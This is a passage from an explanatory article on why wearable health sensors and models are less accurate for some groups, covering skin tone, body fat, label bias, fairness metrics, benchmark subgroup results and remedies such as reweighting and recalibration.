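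Melanin absorbs green light, which most watches use, more strongly than longer wavelengths. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review of smartwatch research, suggests that using red and infrared light could reduce errors in darker skin.

Obesity can weaken the signal further. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, list thicker skin, fewer capillaries and deeper arteries among the reasons. They cite computer simulations, some by members of the same team, of the pulse wave's size relative to the baseline. The wave was up to 15% weaker in the darkest skin type than in the lightest, and more than 60% weaker in severely obese people than in people of normal weight. In another simulation, it was 43% smaller at a body mass index of 45 than at 25.

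Software can still get the pulse rate right from a weaker wave, because it only needs to find when each beat occurs. Suppose the wave is 20 units high in one wearer and 8 in another. With 1 unit of noise, the beats are easy to count in both. If arm movement raises the noise to 6 units, the first wave still stands out but the second barely does. A difference in error between groups could therefore appear during exercise even if it doesn't show at rest.

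### What happened with pulse oximeters

The clearest evidence of unequal error from an optical sensor comes from hospitals. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It divides the pulse wave by the baseline for each colour, then divides the red result by the infrared one to get a ratio, R. The manufacturer converts R to oxygen saturation with a curve fitted to measurements from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is

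saturation (%) = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.92 gives a saturation of 87%, which is dangerously low. If a patient's skin lowered R by about a sixth, to 0.76, the oximeter would show 91%, and a serious problem would look mild.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at nearly the same time. Among oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, the blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88% for 11.7% of readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. In a second dataset, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

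In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) later linked such errors to the care of patients with COVID-19. Among patients with paired measurements, the oximeter had missed a low saturation in 28.5% of Black patients, 29.8% of Hispanic patients, 30.2% of Asian patients and 17.2% of White patients. Doctors also took longer to recognise that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. Both studies used recorded race or ethnicity, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

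In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test an oximeter on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. It had previously recommended at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. The proposal covers medical oximeters but not watches that offer blood oxygen readings as a wellness feature.

Larger tests make the error easier to find but don't remove it. Adding darker-skinned volunteers and fitting one new curve to everyone would produce another compromise, like the correction of 0.5. To be more accurate for everyone, the device has to measure pigmentation or use optics that pigmentation affects less.

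### Mixed results for heart rate at the wrist

The evidence on heart rate measured at the wrist is less consistent. *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* (2017) reports that, in a test of seven devices, heart-rate error was higher in people with darker skin, larger wrists or a higher body mass index. Six of the seven devices still had a median error below 5% during cycling.

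*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) tested six devices on 53 people spread across the range of skin tones and found no significant effect of skin tone on accuracy. Errors were about 30% higher during exercise than at rest, and they also differed between devices. *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices in Various Skin Tones* (Koerber, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies with 469 participants. Four of the studies reported significantly lower accuracy in darker skin.

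The studies may disagree partly because of how researchers measure skin colour. Many use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how easily their skin burns and tans. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) notes that none of the earlier studies had measured the melanin in participants' skin. Researchers also use the scale differently. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) combined the six types into three pairs, while Kostrna and colleagues recruited only types III, IV and V.

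Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults with a mean age of 23. The participants pedalled a recumbent exercise bike and held its side handles to keep their arms still, while a chest strap recorded their heart rate for comparison. The watches' average error was 4.5% in people with skin type V, compared with 2.9% in type III and 2.7% in type IV. After adjusting for body mass index and for each person wearing several watches, the difference was about 1.6 percentage points (p ≈ 0.05).

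Only four participants had skin type V, so one or two unusual people could have produced the difference. A study with so few could also easily miss a real difference. With four people in one group and 54 in the other, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. With 29 in each group, about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study with few dark-skinned participants is therefore weak evidence that a watch works equally well for people with dark skin.

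Missing readings can also hide a difference between groups. Kostrna and colleagues point out that some watches skip a reading when the signal is too poor. Suppose a watch skips 5% of readings on light skin and 30% on dark skin, and the readings it keeps are equally accurate. A study that reports only the error would find no gap, although people with dark skin would have about a quarter less data. A model that needs several days of good data a week might then have to exclude more people with dark skin.

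### Calorie estimates and body fat

The same 58 people also took part in a test of calorie estimates. *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) compared the watches with an analyser that measures the gases a person breathes in and out. Each session consisted of five minutes of rest, ten minutes of cycling and another five minutes of rest. The table combines both papers' results.

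| Watch | Average heart-rate error, beats per minute | Average calorie bias, kcal | Average calorie error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 2.5 | +22 | 36% |
| Garmin Forerunner 955 | 2.9 | +69 | 78% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | 3.4 | +57 | 66% |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | 3.9 | +3 | 32% |

The Fitbit's figures look good partly because the researchers removed seven estimates that were more than 4.5 times the true value, about 13% of its trials. With those included, its average bias was 129 kcal, the largest of the four. The researchers had planned to exclude outliers but set the exact limits while reviewing the data. The average errors in the paper's text, 80 to 110 kcal, also don't match the 31 to 71 kcal in its table.

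Calorie errors grew with body fat on all four watches, but more steeply on some than others. Kostrna wrote in FIU News' *The higher your body fat percentage, the less accurate your smartwatch is* (2026) that errors on some watches ranged from about 50% to 100% or more in people with more body fat. Skin type had no significant effect on calorie error (p = 0.89), but only the same four people in the study had type V skin.

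The study could not determine why body fat mattered, but in the preprint Kostrna and colleagues suggest explanations that fall under three of the four causes. Manufacturers may have developed their formulas on leaner people (too few examples). Soft tissue may move more under the watch (a worse measurement). Circulation and efficiency of movement may also differ in people with more body fat, so that the same heart rate corresponds to different energy use (a real difference in meaning).

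Given the heart-rate results, poor optical measurement is unlikely to be the main explanation. Body fat was unrelated to the size of the heart-rate error in these participants, although it was associated with a shift in the error's direction. The Garmin was second best at measuring heart rate but had the largest calorie error in the table.

A published formula shows how little a small heart-rate error should matter. Lertyongphati, Udomkhwamsuk and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of central adiposity on the heart rate and calorie estimation accuracy*, used this one for women, with energy in kilojoules per minute, heart rate H in beats per minute, weight W in kilograms and age A in years:

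energy = −20.4022 + 0.4472H − 0.1263W + 0.074A

In the formula for women, a heart-rate error of 4 beats per minute changes estimated energy use by 1.8 kilojoules (0.43 kcal) per minute, or about 9 kcal over a 20-minute session. The formula for men gives about 12 kcal. The Garmin's average bias was 69 kcal. Watches use their own unpublished formulas, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the error arises after the watch has measured heart rate.

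The formula also includes weight but not body fat, so it gives the same answer for two women of the same age, weight and heart rate, even if one has 25% body fat and the other 45%. The researchers in Miami likewise entered each participant's age, sex, height and weight into the watches. More training data would not help such a formula distinguish the two women unless one of its inputs was related to body fat.

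Lertyongphati and colleagues found that even cheap watches gave calorie estimates close to the reference value. But they calculated that reference by putting heart rate from a chest strap into the same formula, so their test could show the effect of heart-rate errors but not whether the formula itself was wrong for some people.

### When the label is biased

An error in the label is harder to notice, because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. The best-known example comes from hospital records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical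 costs.

Cost is a convenient label because insurers record it for everyone, and it is related to need because sick people usually cost more to treat. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software learned this difference correctly, so it gave Black patients lower scores than White patients at the same level of illness.

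At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so the bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

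More cost data would have made the software better at predicting costs but no fairer. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the label from cost to a combination of health and cost, however, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Wearable models can inherit bias from the devices used to train them. Suppose developers train a watch to estimate blood oxygen by matching a finger oximeter. A patient with dark skin has a true saturation of 87%, but the oximeter shows 91%. A watch that also shows 91% would appear to have no error in the developers' test. They would need blood tests to find the 4-point error.

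Diagnoses can also be less reliable in one group or country than in another because doctors miss more cases there. If the missed cases are mostly mild, the recorded cases will make the disease look more severe in that group than it is.

### When the same signal means something different

Even with a good sensor, accurate labels and enough participants, a model can fail because a condition appears differently in different people. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk*. They trained models on behaviour sensed by the phones of several hundred people across the United States, with a depression questionnaire as the label.

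Adler and colleagues looked for groups in which the model gave people with depression lower risk scores than healthier people in other groups. They found such errors across demographic and socioeconomic groups. They also found that the behaviours associated with depression were inconsistent across groups. They argue that this inconsistency explains why models that worked in small, similar groups of people have been less accurate in larger and more varied ones.

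An invented example shows how a minority can end up with predictions that are worse than guessing. Suppose each extra hour of phone use at night goes with a depression score one point higher in 80% of people and one point lower in the other 20%, perhaps because many of them are night-shift workers who use their phones during breaks. If night-time phone use has the same average and spread in both groups, a single straight line fitted to everyone has a slope of

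0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The model will rank most people correctly but put the night-shift workers in the wrong order. Collecting more data in the same proportions would leave the slope at 0.6. Adding working hours as an input would let the model learn a separate slope for each group. This can work better than adding a broad attribute such as ethnicity or income, because working hours are more closely related to the cause of the difference and vary widely within ethnic and income groups.

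Estimates of exercise intensity may also be less accurate for some groups. Lertyongphati and colleagues divided 40 healthy adults by waist-to-height ratio. The 22 people with higher ratios reported more effort than the others while running and recovering, although the two groups' heart rates did not differ significantly. A watch that judged effort from heart rate alone would underestimate how hard a run felt to the higher-ratio group, even if it measured their pulse accurately.

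### Measuring fairness

Researchers checking whether a model treats groups fairly have to decide what should be equal. Equal sensitivity means the model detects the same share of ill people in every group. Equal calibration means a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group, so 30% of people with a score of 30% have the condition, whichever group they belong to. These two goals can conflict when the condition is more common in one group.

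A watch's model might give everyone a score of either 30% or 10% and be perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. The watch would alert everyone who scores 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 30% | 500 people, 150 ill | 200 people, 60 ill |
| Score of 10% | 500 people, 50 ill | 800 people, 80 ill |
| Prevalence | 20% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 150 / 200 = 75% | 60 / 140 = 43% |

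To reach a sensitivity of 75% in group B, the watch would have to detect 105 of the 140 ill people. It could do this by also alerting 450 of the people with a score of 10%, about 45 of whom are ill. False alerts in group B would rise from 140 to 545, while people in group A with the same risk would get no alert. If the developers instead changed those 450 scores to 30%, only 105 of the 650 people in group B with that score would be ill, so a score of 30% would mean a risk of 16% in that group.

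The conflict also arises when a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, because its alerts are then correct more often in the group with the higher prevalence, as with the atrial fibrillation alerts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If prevalence differs between groups and an imperfect score is calibrated in every group, the average score must differ between groups for ill people, healthy people or both.

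Whether to prioritise equal sensitivity or calibration depends on how the model is used. For a watch that tells people to see a doctor, missed cases may be the main concern, which favours equal sensitivity. If a patient and doctor will use the number itself to decide on a treatment, calibration matters more. Neither measure protects against a biased label, since both are calculated from that label.

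A third approach is to report worst-group performance, the result in the group the model serves least well. The model at the start of this section had error rates of 5% and 25%. Suppose an alternative has error rates of 7% and 12%. Its average error is higher, at 7.25% instead of 6%, but its worst-group error is less than half as large. Developers can make sensitivity equal across groups by missing more cases in the better-served group, but that would not improve the worst-group result. Some training methods aim to reduce worst-group error directly.

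### Women's scores in the OpenMHC benchmark

OpenMHC is one of the few public wearable benchmarks that reports worst-group performance. It has 32 prediction tasks, such as estimating age or identifying a medical condition. It also tests imputation (filling gaps in a day's data) and forecasting of the next 24 hours. These tasks have different units, so Schuetz and colleagues combine them in a skill score:

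skill = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / reference method's error)

A skill of 20% means the model's errors were typically 20% smaller than the reference's, and a negative skill means they were larger. The geometric mean treats improvements and losses symmetrically. If a model halves the error on one task and doubles it on another, the mean ratio is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 and the skill is zero. For tasks scored by a measure such as correlation, the benchmark uses 1 minus that measure as the error. It also keeps each ratio between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result can't dominate the mean.

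Schuetz and colleagues calculate the skill score separately for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. The worst-subgroup score is the lowest of the four. For imputation, the reference method repeats the last recorded value until a new one arrives. Of the 15 other methods, 14 scored lowest on women, and all 15 scored lower on women than on men. The table shows four of these methods.

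| Imputation method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| LSM-2, a foundation model, with seven days of data | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| LSM-2 with one day of data | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Straight line between known values | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| BRITS, a smaller neural network | 0.4% | 9.3% |

Relative to the reference, women's errors were about 7% larger than men's with one-day LSM-2 and 10% larger with BRITS, but only 2% larger with the straight-line method, which joins the values on either side of a gap in the data. The cohort is 77% male among people whose sex is known, and this could add to the difference between women's and men's errors for the trained methods. It can't explain the difference for the straight-line method, which has no training data and would give the same results whatever the sex of the other participants.

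The reference method, which repeats the last value, may partly explain the difference in skill scores, because the benchmark compares the model's error in each group with the reference error in that group. Suppose the reference error is 10 in men and 8 in women, and a model reduces these to 4.0 and 3.4. Its skill is 60% in men and 57.5% in women, even though it is more accurate for women. The reference error might be lower in women because their data contain longer stretches in which the values don't change. The raw errors for each sex would show whether the reference method contributed to the difference in skill.

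Women and men may also have contributed different kinds of data. Men made up a much smaller share of the people who joined in later years, and the available data changed over the same period. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of active participants with sleep data rose from 13% to 80%, and the share with heart rate data from a watch rose from 47% to 80%. A difference in errors between the sexes could therefore partly reflect when people joined and which sensors they had.

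Fourteen out of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the methods were tested on the same 343 women and 1,331 men. If the women's recordings happened to include unusually difficult gaps, most methods would do worse on them. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for one-day LSM-2 barely overlap, at 57.5% to 61.3% for women and 61.1% to 63.1% for men.

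The other parts of the benchmark do not show the same pattern. In the prediction tasks, only one of seven methods had its lowest skill in women. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had a skill of 14.9% in women and 10.9% in men. In forecasting, one of nine methods had its lowest skill in women, while seven had their lowest in people under 40, even though this group makes up about half the cohort. A shortage of women in the training data is therefore not enough to explain the benchmark's subgroup results. A direct test would train the same model on groups of equal size with different shares of women, then compare its raw errors on the same female participants.

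The worst-subgroup score also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several scores that each vary by chance. If a model were equally good in four separate groups, and each score had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the lowest score would be about 3 points below the true value on average. Scores for small groups vary most, so those groups are the most likely to come last. OpenMHC's four groups overlap, since everyone with a known age and sex belongs to two of them. The benchmark has no separate score for combinations such as women under 40.

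Schuetz and colleagues did not evaluate performance separately by ethnic group because about two-thirds of the participants had not reported their ethnicity. The test set contains 29 people who identified as Black. If 10% of them had a condition, there would be about three cases, and detecting one more or one fewer would change the measured sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

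## How to improve transfer and check it

Developers can try to improve how well a model transfers while recruiting participants, while training the model, and after the model is finished. Each method needs different data and suits different kinds of distribution shift.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas and free devices | Money, devices and time to recruit | Covariate shift, including kinds of people the cohort lacks |
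| Reweighting | The make-up of the target population, and some volunteers of every kind | Covariate shift |
| Worst-group training | The group of every training participant | A group with too few examples |
| Methods that seek stable features | Several different training cohorts | Covariate shift, and concept shift that already shows up between the training cohorts |
| Recalibration | Local prevalence, or outcomes for some local people | Prevalence shift and simple forms of concept shift |
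| Personalisation | Data from each user, sometimes with labels | Differences between people in what a signal means |

None of them can recover a signal that the sensor missed, and most leave a biased label as it was.

### Recruiting people who don't own a device

A quota sets a minimum number of participants from each group, and recruiters keep looking until they reach it. Quotas achieve little for groups who rarely own the device, unless the study also supplies one. All of Us, the American research programme, supplied devices on a large scale. It already collected data from people who owned a Fitbit, and from 2021 it also gave free Fitbits to participants it invited. *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups.

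| | Owned a Fitbit | Received a Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| Aged 75 or over | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

In every age band, people who were given a Fitbit walked less than people who already owned one, so the free devices brought in less active people as well as older ones. The two groups together are 68.1% White and 7.2% Black. SensorFM's developers published figures of 54.7% and 15.4% for All of Us, which therefore seem to describe the whole programme rather than just its Fitbit wearers.

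Free devices narrowed the gaps in representation but did not close them. *11 million days of longitudinal wearable data reveal novel future health insights* covers participants who also shared medical records. Black participants made up 4.8% of those who owned their device, 10.5% of those who received a free Fitbit and 16.5% of everyone in the programme with medical records, so the free devices closed about half of the gap. They closed about three-quarters of the gap for participants with household incomes under $35,000.

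The published version of that study, *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, reports that fewer of the people who received a Fitbit had a full year of data. Many of them could not yet have worn theirs for a year, because All of Us began large-scale recruitment for the free devices between April and June 2023 and the data end on 30 September 2023. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they stopped wearing their devices sooner.

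Supplying a device does not ensure that people wear it. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* describes a Fitbit study that enrolled 172 patients, 44.8% of them Hispanic. Only 82 wore the device for at least 20 hours a day on at least seven days, and 37% of those were Hispanic. Reasons for not wearing it included forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with the technology. A study that sets enrolment quotas may therefore fall short of those quotas in its usable data, unless it also pays for reminders, support in other languages and alternative straps.

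Quotas also can't guarantee that recruits are typical of their group. For example, a study could fill its places for people over 80 with unusually fit 80-year-olds. Patten and colleagues described who joined but did not test whether models trained on the broader cohort transfer better.

### Giving some groups more weight in training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all training examples. If group g supplies a share s_g of the examples and has an average loss of L_g, ordinary training minimises

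s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + …

Reweighting replaces these shares with others, such as equal shares or the groups' shares of the target population. The importance weights described earlier do the latter. Worst-group training, often called GroupDRO, minimises the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the software measures each group's loss during training and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

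The earlier example shows the risk, in which 5% of people need a correction of +10 and the model can't tell them from the rest.

| Training | Correction | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Worst-group | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Worst-group training makes the errors equal, but the majority's squared error becomes 100 times larger.

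Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, tried both methods on pulse recordings (PPG). They took a foundation model pretrained mostly on PPG from intensive care, adapted it to estimate heart rate using one of three datasets, and tested it on the other two. One dataset came from wrist sensors in daily life, one from fingertips held against a phone camera and one from hospital monitors. The table gives the average error in beats per minute, with the difference between men's and women's errors in brackets.

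| Adapted on → tested on | Ordinary training | Reweighted by sex | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist → phone | 19.2 (2.4) | 13.4 (1.3) | 15.5 (0.7) |
| Wrist → hospital | 24.7 (0.8) | 22.7 (1.1) | 22.5 (1.2) |
| Phone → wrist | 17.6 (7.0) | 17.7 (6.9) | 18.2 (7.1) |
| Phone → hospital | 24.7 (0.9) | 24.6 (0.9) | 20.1 (1.9) |
| Hospital → phone | 18.7 (4.9) | 29.6 (3.8) | 37.0 (2.0) |
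| Hospital → wrist | 35.0 (6.8) | 25.2 (7.6) | 42.2 (7.3) |

Reweighting narrowed the gap between the sexes in three of the paper's six tests, and worst-group training narrowed it in two. A third method, which trained the model to hide the person's sex, also narrowed it in only two. These results are much more mixed than the abstract's claim that the first two methods significantly reduce the gap without compromising accuracy.

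In the transfer from hospital to phone data, worst-group training more than halved the gap in error between men and women, but it raised the error for both, from 16.2 to 36.1 beats per minute in men and from 21.1 to 37.9 in women. Even the ordinary model was poor. On the phone data, a device that always displayed 76 would have been within 11 beats of the true heart rate at least half the time.

Some of the improvements may also be due to chance. Women supplied 54% of the wrist recordings, so reweighting multiplied their share by only 0.92 and men's by 1.09. Such a small change is unlikely to explain a 30% fall in error on the phone data. The reweighted model's result also falls within the 95% interval for the ordinary model's error, which ran from 12.6 to 25.9.

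Worst-group training came closest to achieving its purpose when Panchumarthi and colleagues both adapted and tested the model on phone data. Men's error fell from 11.5 to 11.0 beats per minute, while women's rose from 8.4 to 10.8. The gap almost disappeared, mostly because the model became less accurate for women. On the wrist and hospital datasets, the method increased error for both sexes.

### Looking for patterns that hold in every cohort

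Other methods are designed to make a model rely only on patterns that stay the same across cohorts. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features from which a single formula gives the best predictions in every training cohort. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) adds a second network that learns to identify which cohort a recording came from, and trains the encoder to prevent it from doing so. Both methods need data from several cohorts. If diabetes is more common in one cohort than in another, training the encoder to hide the cohort may also remove signs of diabetes.

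The main historical test of these methods for depression is GLOBEM. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*GLOBEM Dataset*, 2022) followed students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. They gave participants Fitbits and paid them up to $245 a year. 497 people contributed 705 person-years of data. The models used four weeks of phone and Fitbit data to predict whether a student would report at least mild depressive symptoms on a questionnaire.

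Xu and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows six of the algorithms they tested.

| Algorithm | Later weeks, same people and year | A year left out of training | Before the pandemic to after, and the reverse | Same people, another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's association rules | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
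| Chikersal's boosted trees | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 0.568 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| Same network with IRM | 0.573 | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| Same network with DANN | 0.526 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.482 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |

The algorithm that did best within a year did no better than guessing in a new one. IRM and DANN barely differed from ordinary training. Reorder, which the same team developed and which also learns to put shuffled data back in order, had the best result for a new year, a balanced accuracy of 0.547. That could mean detecting 55% of students with symptoms while giving false alerts to 46% of the others.

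Behaviour changed greatly between the four years. Daily steps fell by nearly half after the pandemic began, and a simple classifier trained on 100 users identified the year a day's data came from 91% of the time.

Newer results for mood are similar. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 reports of momentary feelings from 282 Korean students with Android phones and Fitbits, in three yearly rounds from 2020 to 2022. The best methods' AUROC, averaged over four outcomes including stress, was 0.598 on later data from people in the training set, 0.568 on new people in the same year and 0.542 in a new year.

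In the new-year test, ordinary models averaged 0.538 and methods designed to find stable features averaged 0.542. Methods that also adapted to unlabelled data from the new year averaged 0.529, although they had done best on new people within the same year. Neither type of method beat ordinary decision trees. Participants, devices and questionnaires differed between years, so the drop in performance does not reflect the effect of time alone.

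Activity recognition should suit these methods better, because "walking" means nearly the same thing in every dataset. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on new datasets and phone positions. They compared 12 alternative training objectives with ordinary training, and the alternatives rarely beat it consistently. Among methods used alone, changes to the network's internal structure gave the clearest gains. Some combinations worked better than the individual methods in them.

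Some results are more positive, though they usually come from the developers of a new method. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025) reports that its method beat the best existing one by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on new people in three activity datasets. On one of those datasets, worst-group training and two other established methods did worse than ordinary training.

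Napoli and Borin also found that developers often fail to pick the best version of a model. Training produces many saved versions, and developers normally choose the one that scores best on held-out data from the training datasets. This method captured only 53% of the gain available from choosing the best version for a new dataset, and 26% for a new phone position. Developers might capture some of the remaining gain with a small labelled sample from the target population, even if they used it only to choose between versions.

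### Adjusting a finished model

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities without retraining the model. When only prevalence has changed, developers can shift the constant in the formula, as described earlier. With outcomes from some local people, they can also fit a slope:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for one group of local people and a 20% risk for another, but 12% of the first group and 23% of the second turn out to have the condition. Adjusting the predicted log-odds with an intercept α of −0.5 and a slope β of 0.5 corrects both figures. A β below 1 moderates predictions that were too extreme.

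Even recalibration needs a reasonably large local sample. If 20 of 200 local people have a condition, the 95% interval for its prevalence runs from about 6.5% to 15%. Recalibration also leaves the ranking of people unchanged as long as β is positive, so it can't raise the AUROC. GLOBEM's models could be better calibrated afterward, but they still would not be useful.

Evidence for recalibration on wearable data is mostly indirect. The lower activity threshold for older adults and Montazeri and colleagues' adjustments for each accelerometer are related remedies, but they apply to movement readings rather than a model's predicted probabilities.

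Retraining on local data can improve accuracy much more. In the *FairTune* experiments, the error on the wrist dataset was 4.3 beats per minute for the model adapted on that dataset, 17.6 for the model adapted on the phone data, and 35.0 for the model adapted on the hospital data. On the hospital dataset, the error was 9.8 for the locally adapted model and 24.7 for each of the other two. If the training and test data included recordings from the same people, the local models' advantage would come partly from having been trained on those people.

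Personalisation adjusts the model to one user. The simplest version, which needs no labels, subtracts a person's usual value from each reading and divides by that person's usual range, so a resting pulse of 70 counts as high for someone who normally has 55. When Xu and colleagues did this with GLOBEM's features, data from different years became somewhat harder to tell apart, but the differences between people and years remained.

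This adjustment can also remove information a model needs. Someone who has been depressed since buying the watch has no healthy baseline in the data, and subtracting their average hides the low activity that might have revealed the depression. The adjustment is therefore better suited to detecting changes in a person's state than lasting conditions.

The main argument for personalising a model with a user's own labels is that a fixed model can fail badly for a few people. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) reports that a model tested on new people worked well for most but had an accuracy below 64% for 3 of 21. The eight-country mood study showed large gains from personalisation, but its test mixed earlier and later reports. In *EmoPhone*, the test data came after the training data, and including a user's own earlier data was associated with an AUROC only 0.03 higher.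 Users also have to supply the labels, and one diabetes diagnosis gives a personalised model almost nothing to learn from.

### Testing on new people, places and devices

Test data should differ from the training data in the same ways that future users will. To test transfer to new countries, developers leave one country out of training, test the model there and repeat this for each country. They can do the same with clinics and device makers. They must also not use the held-out data to choose features, thresholds or saved versions of the model.

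A test on a held-out year or device maker can still include people from the training data. Some GLOBEM participants returned in later years, for example, and *EmoPhone* had 14 such people. A strict test of a new year would remove returning participants, and a strict test of a new device maker would use new people as well as new watches.

Developers should report results for each held-out country or maker separately. If a model has AUROCs of 0.80, 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.61 on five makers' watches, the average of 0.76 is lower than four of the scores and much higher than the fifth. A sixth maker's watch could resemble the one that scored 0.61. Testing thousands more wearers of the first five makers' watches would not show whether it does, because the test would still cover only five makers.

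Each subgroup's result also needs an interval. For a sensitivity of p measured on n people who have the condition, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a sensitivity of 80% and 19 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 19) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 cases. SensorFM's labelled cohort has 19 people aged 80 or over, so even if all of them had a condition, the sensitivity estimate for that age group would have the 18-point margin.

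| Cases in the subgroup | Interval around 80% | People to test if 2% have the condition | People to test if 10% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | ±18 points | 950 | 190 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 2,500 | 500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 12,300 | 2,460 |

The formula is only approximate for small groups, where the Wilson interval is more accurate. If a model detects 15 of 19 cases, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 57% to 91%. Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes more people. With 246 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 492 cases in each.

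Developers can avoid testing 12,300 people to find 246 cases by recruiting known patients from clinics. But clinic patients may have more severe disease, which can make sensitivity look too high. The number recruited also doesn't reflect how common the condition is among users, so developers would still need a sample from the target population to estimate how many alerts will be correct.

Privacy rules limit which subgroups developers can report. European Union law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data, which companies generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. All of Us records ethnicity but withholds counts below 20, which hides the number of Pacific Islanders in each of its two Fitbit groups. A company can instead run a separate test study in which volunteers agree to give their ethnicity or have their skin tone measured, so that it doesn't need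 to store that information for every customer.

### How to spend a fixed budget

A team with limited money can recruit a large convenience sample of people who already own the device, recruit a smaller balanced sample, or collect data in each place where it plans to use the model.

The convenience sample can contain more people from under-represented groups, despite their smaller share. Suppose a team has $400,000, and recruiting a participant costs $50 if they own a device and $400 if they need one. The team can recruit 8,000 owners or 1,000 people without devices. With the same mix of people as All of Us, the samples would include roughly these numbers:

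| | 8,000 owners | 1,000 people given devices |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 440 | 100 |
| Aged 75 or over | 240 | 100 |
| Serious difficulty walking | 610 | 160 |
| Aged 85 or over | 8 | 7 |

Wearable owners can also donate years of past data on the day they join a study. Few options are better for pretraining an encoder, which needs many varied signals but no labels.

A larger sample does not remove bias. Suppose 10% of a population has a condition, but only 7% of device owners do. A random sample of 100 people would typically be off by about 3 points too, so for estimating this rate, 8,000 owners are about as useful as 100 randomly chosen people. A balanced sample of 1,000 could also use quotas to include 200 people aged 85 or over, compared with 8 among the 8,000 owners. This makes a balanced sample particularly useful for testing, where each subgroup needs enough cases.

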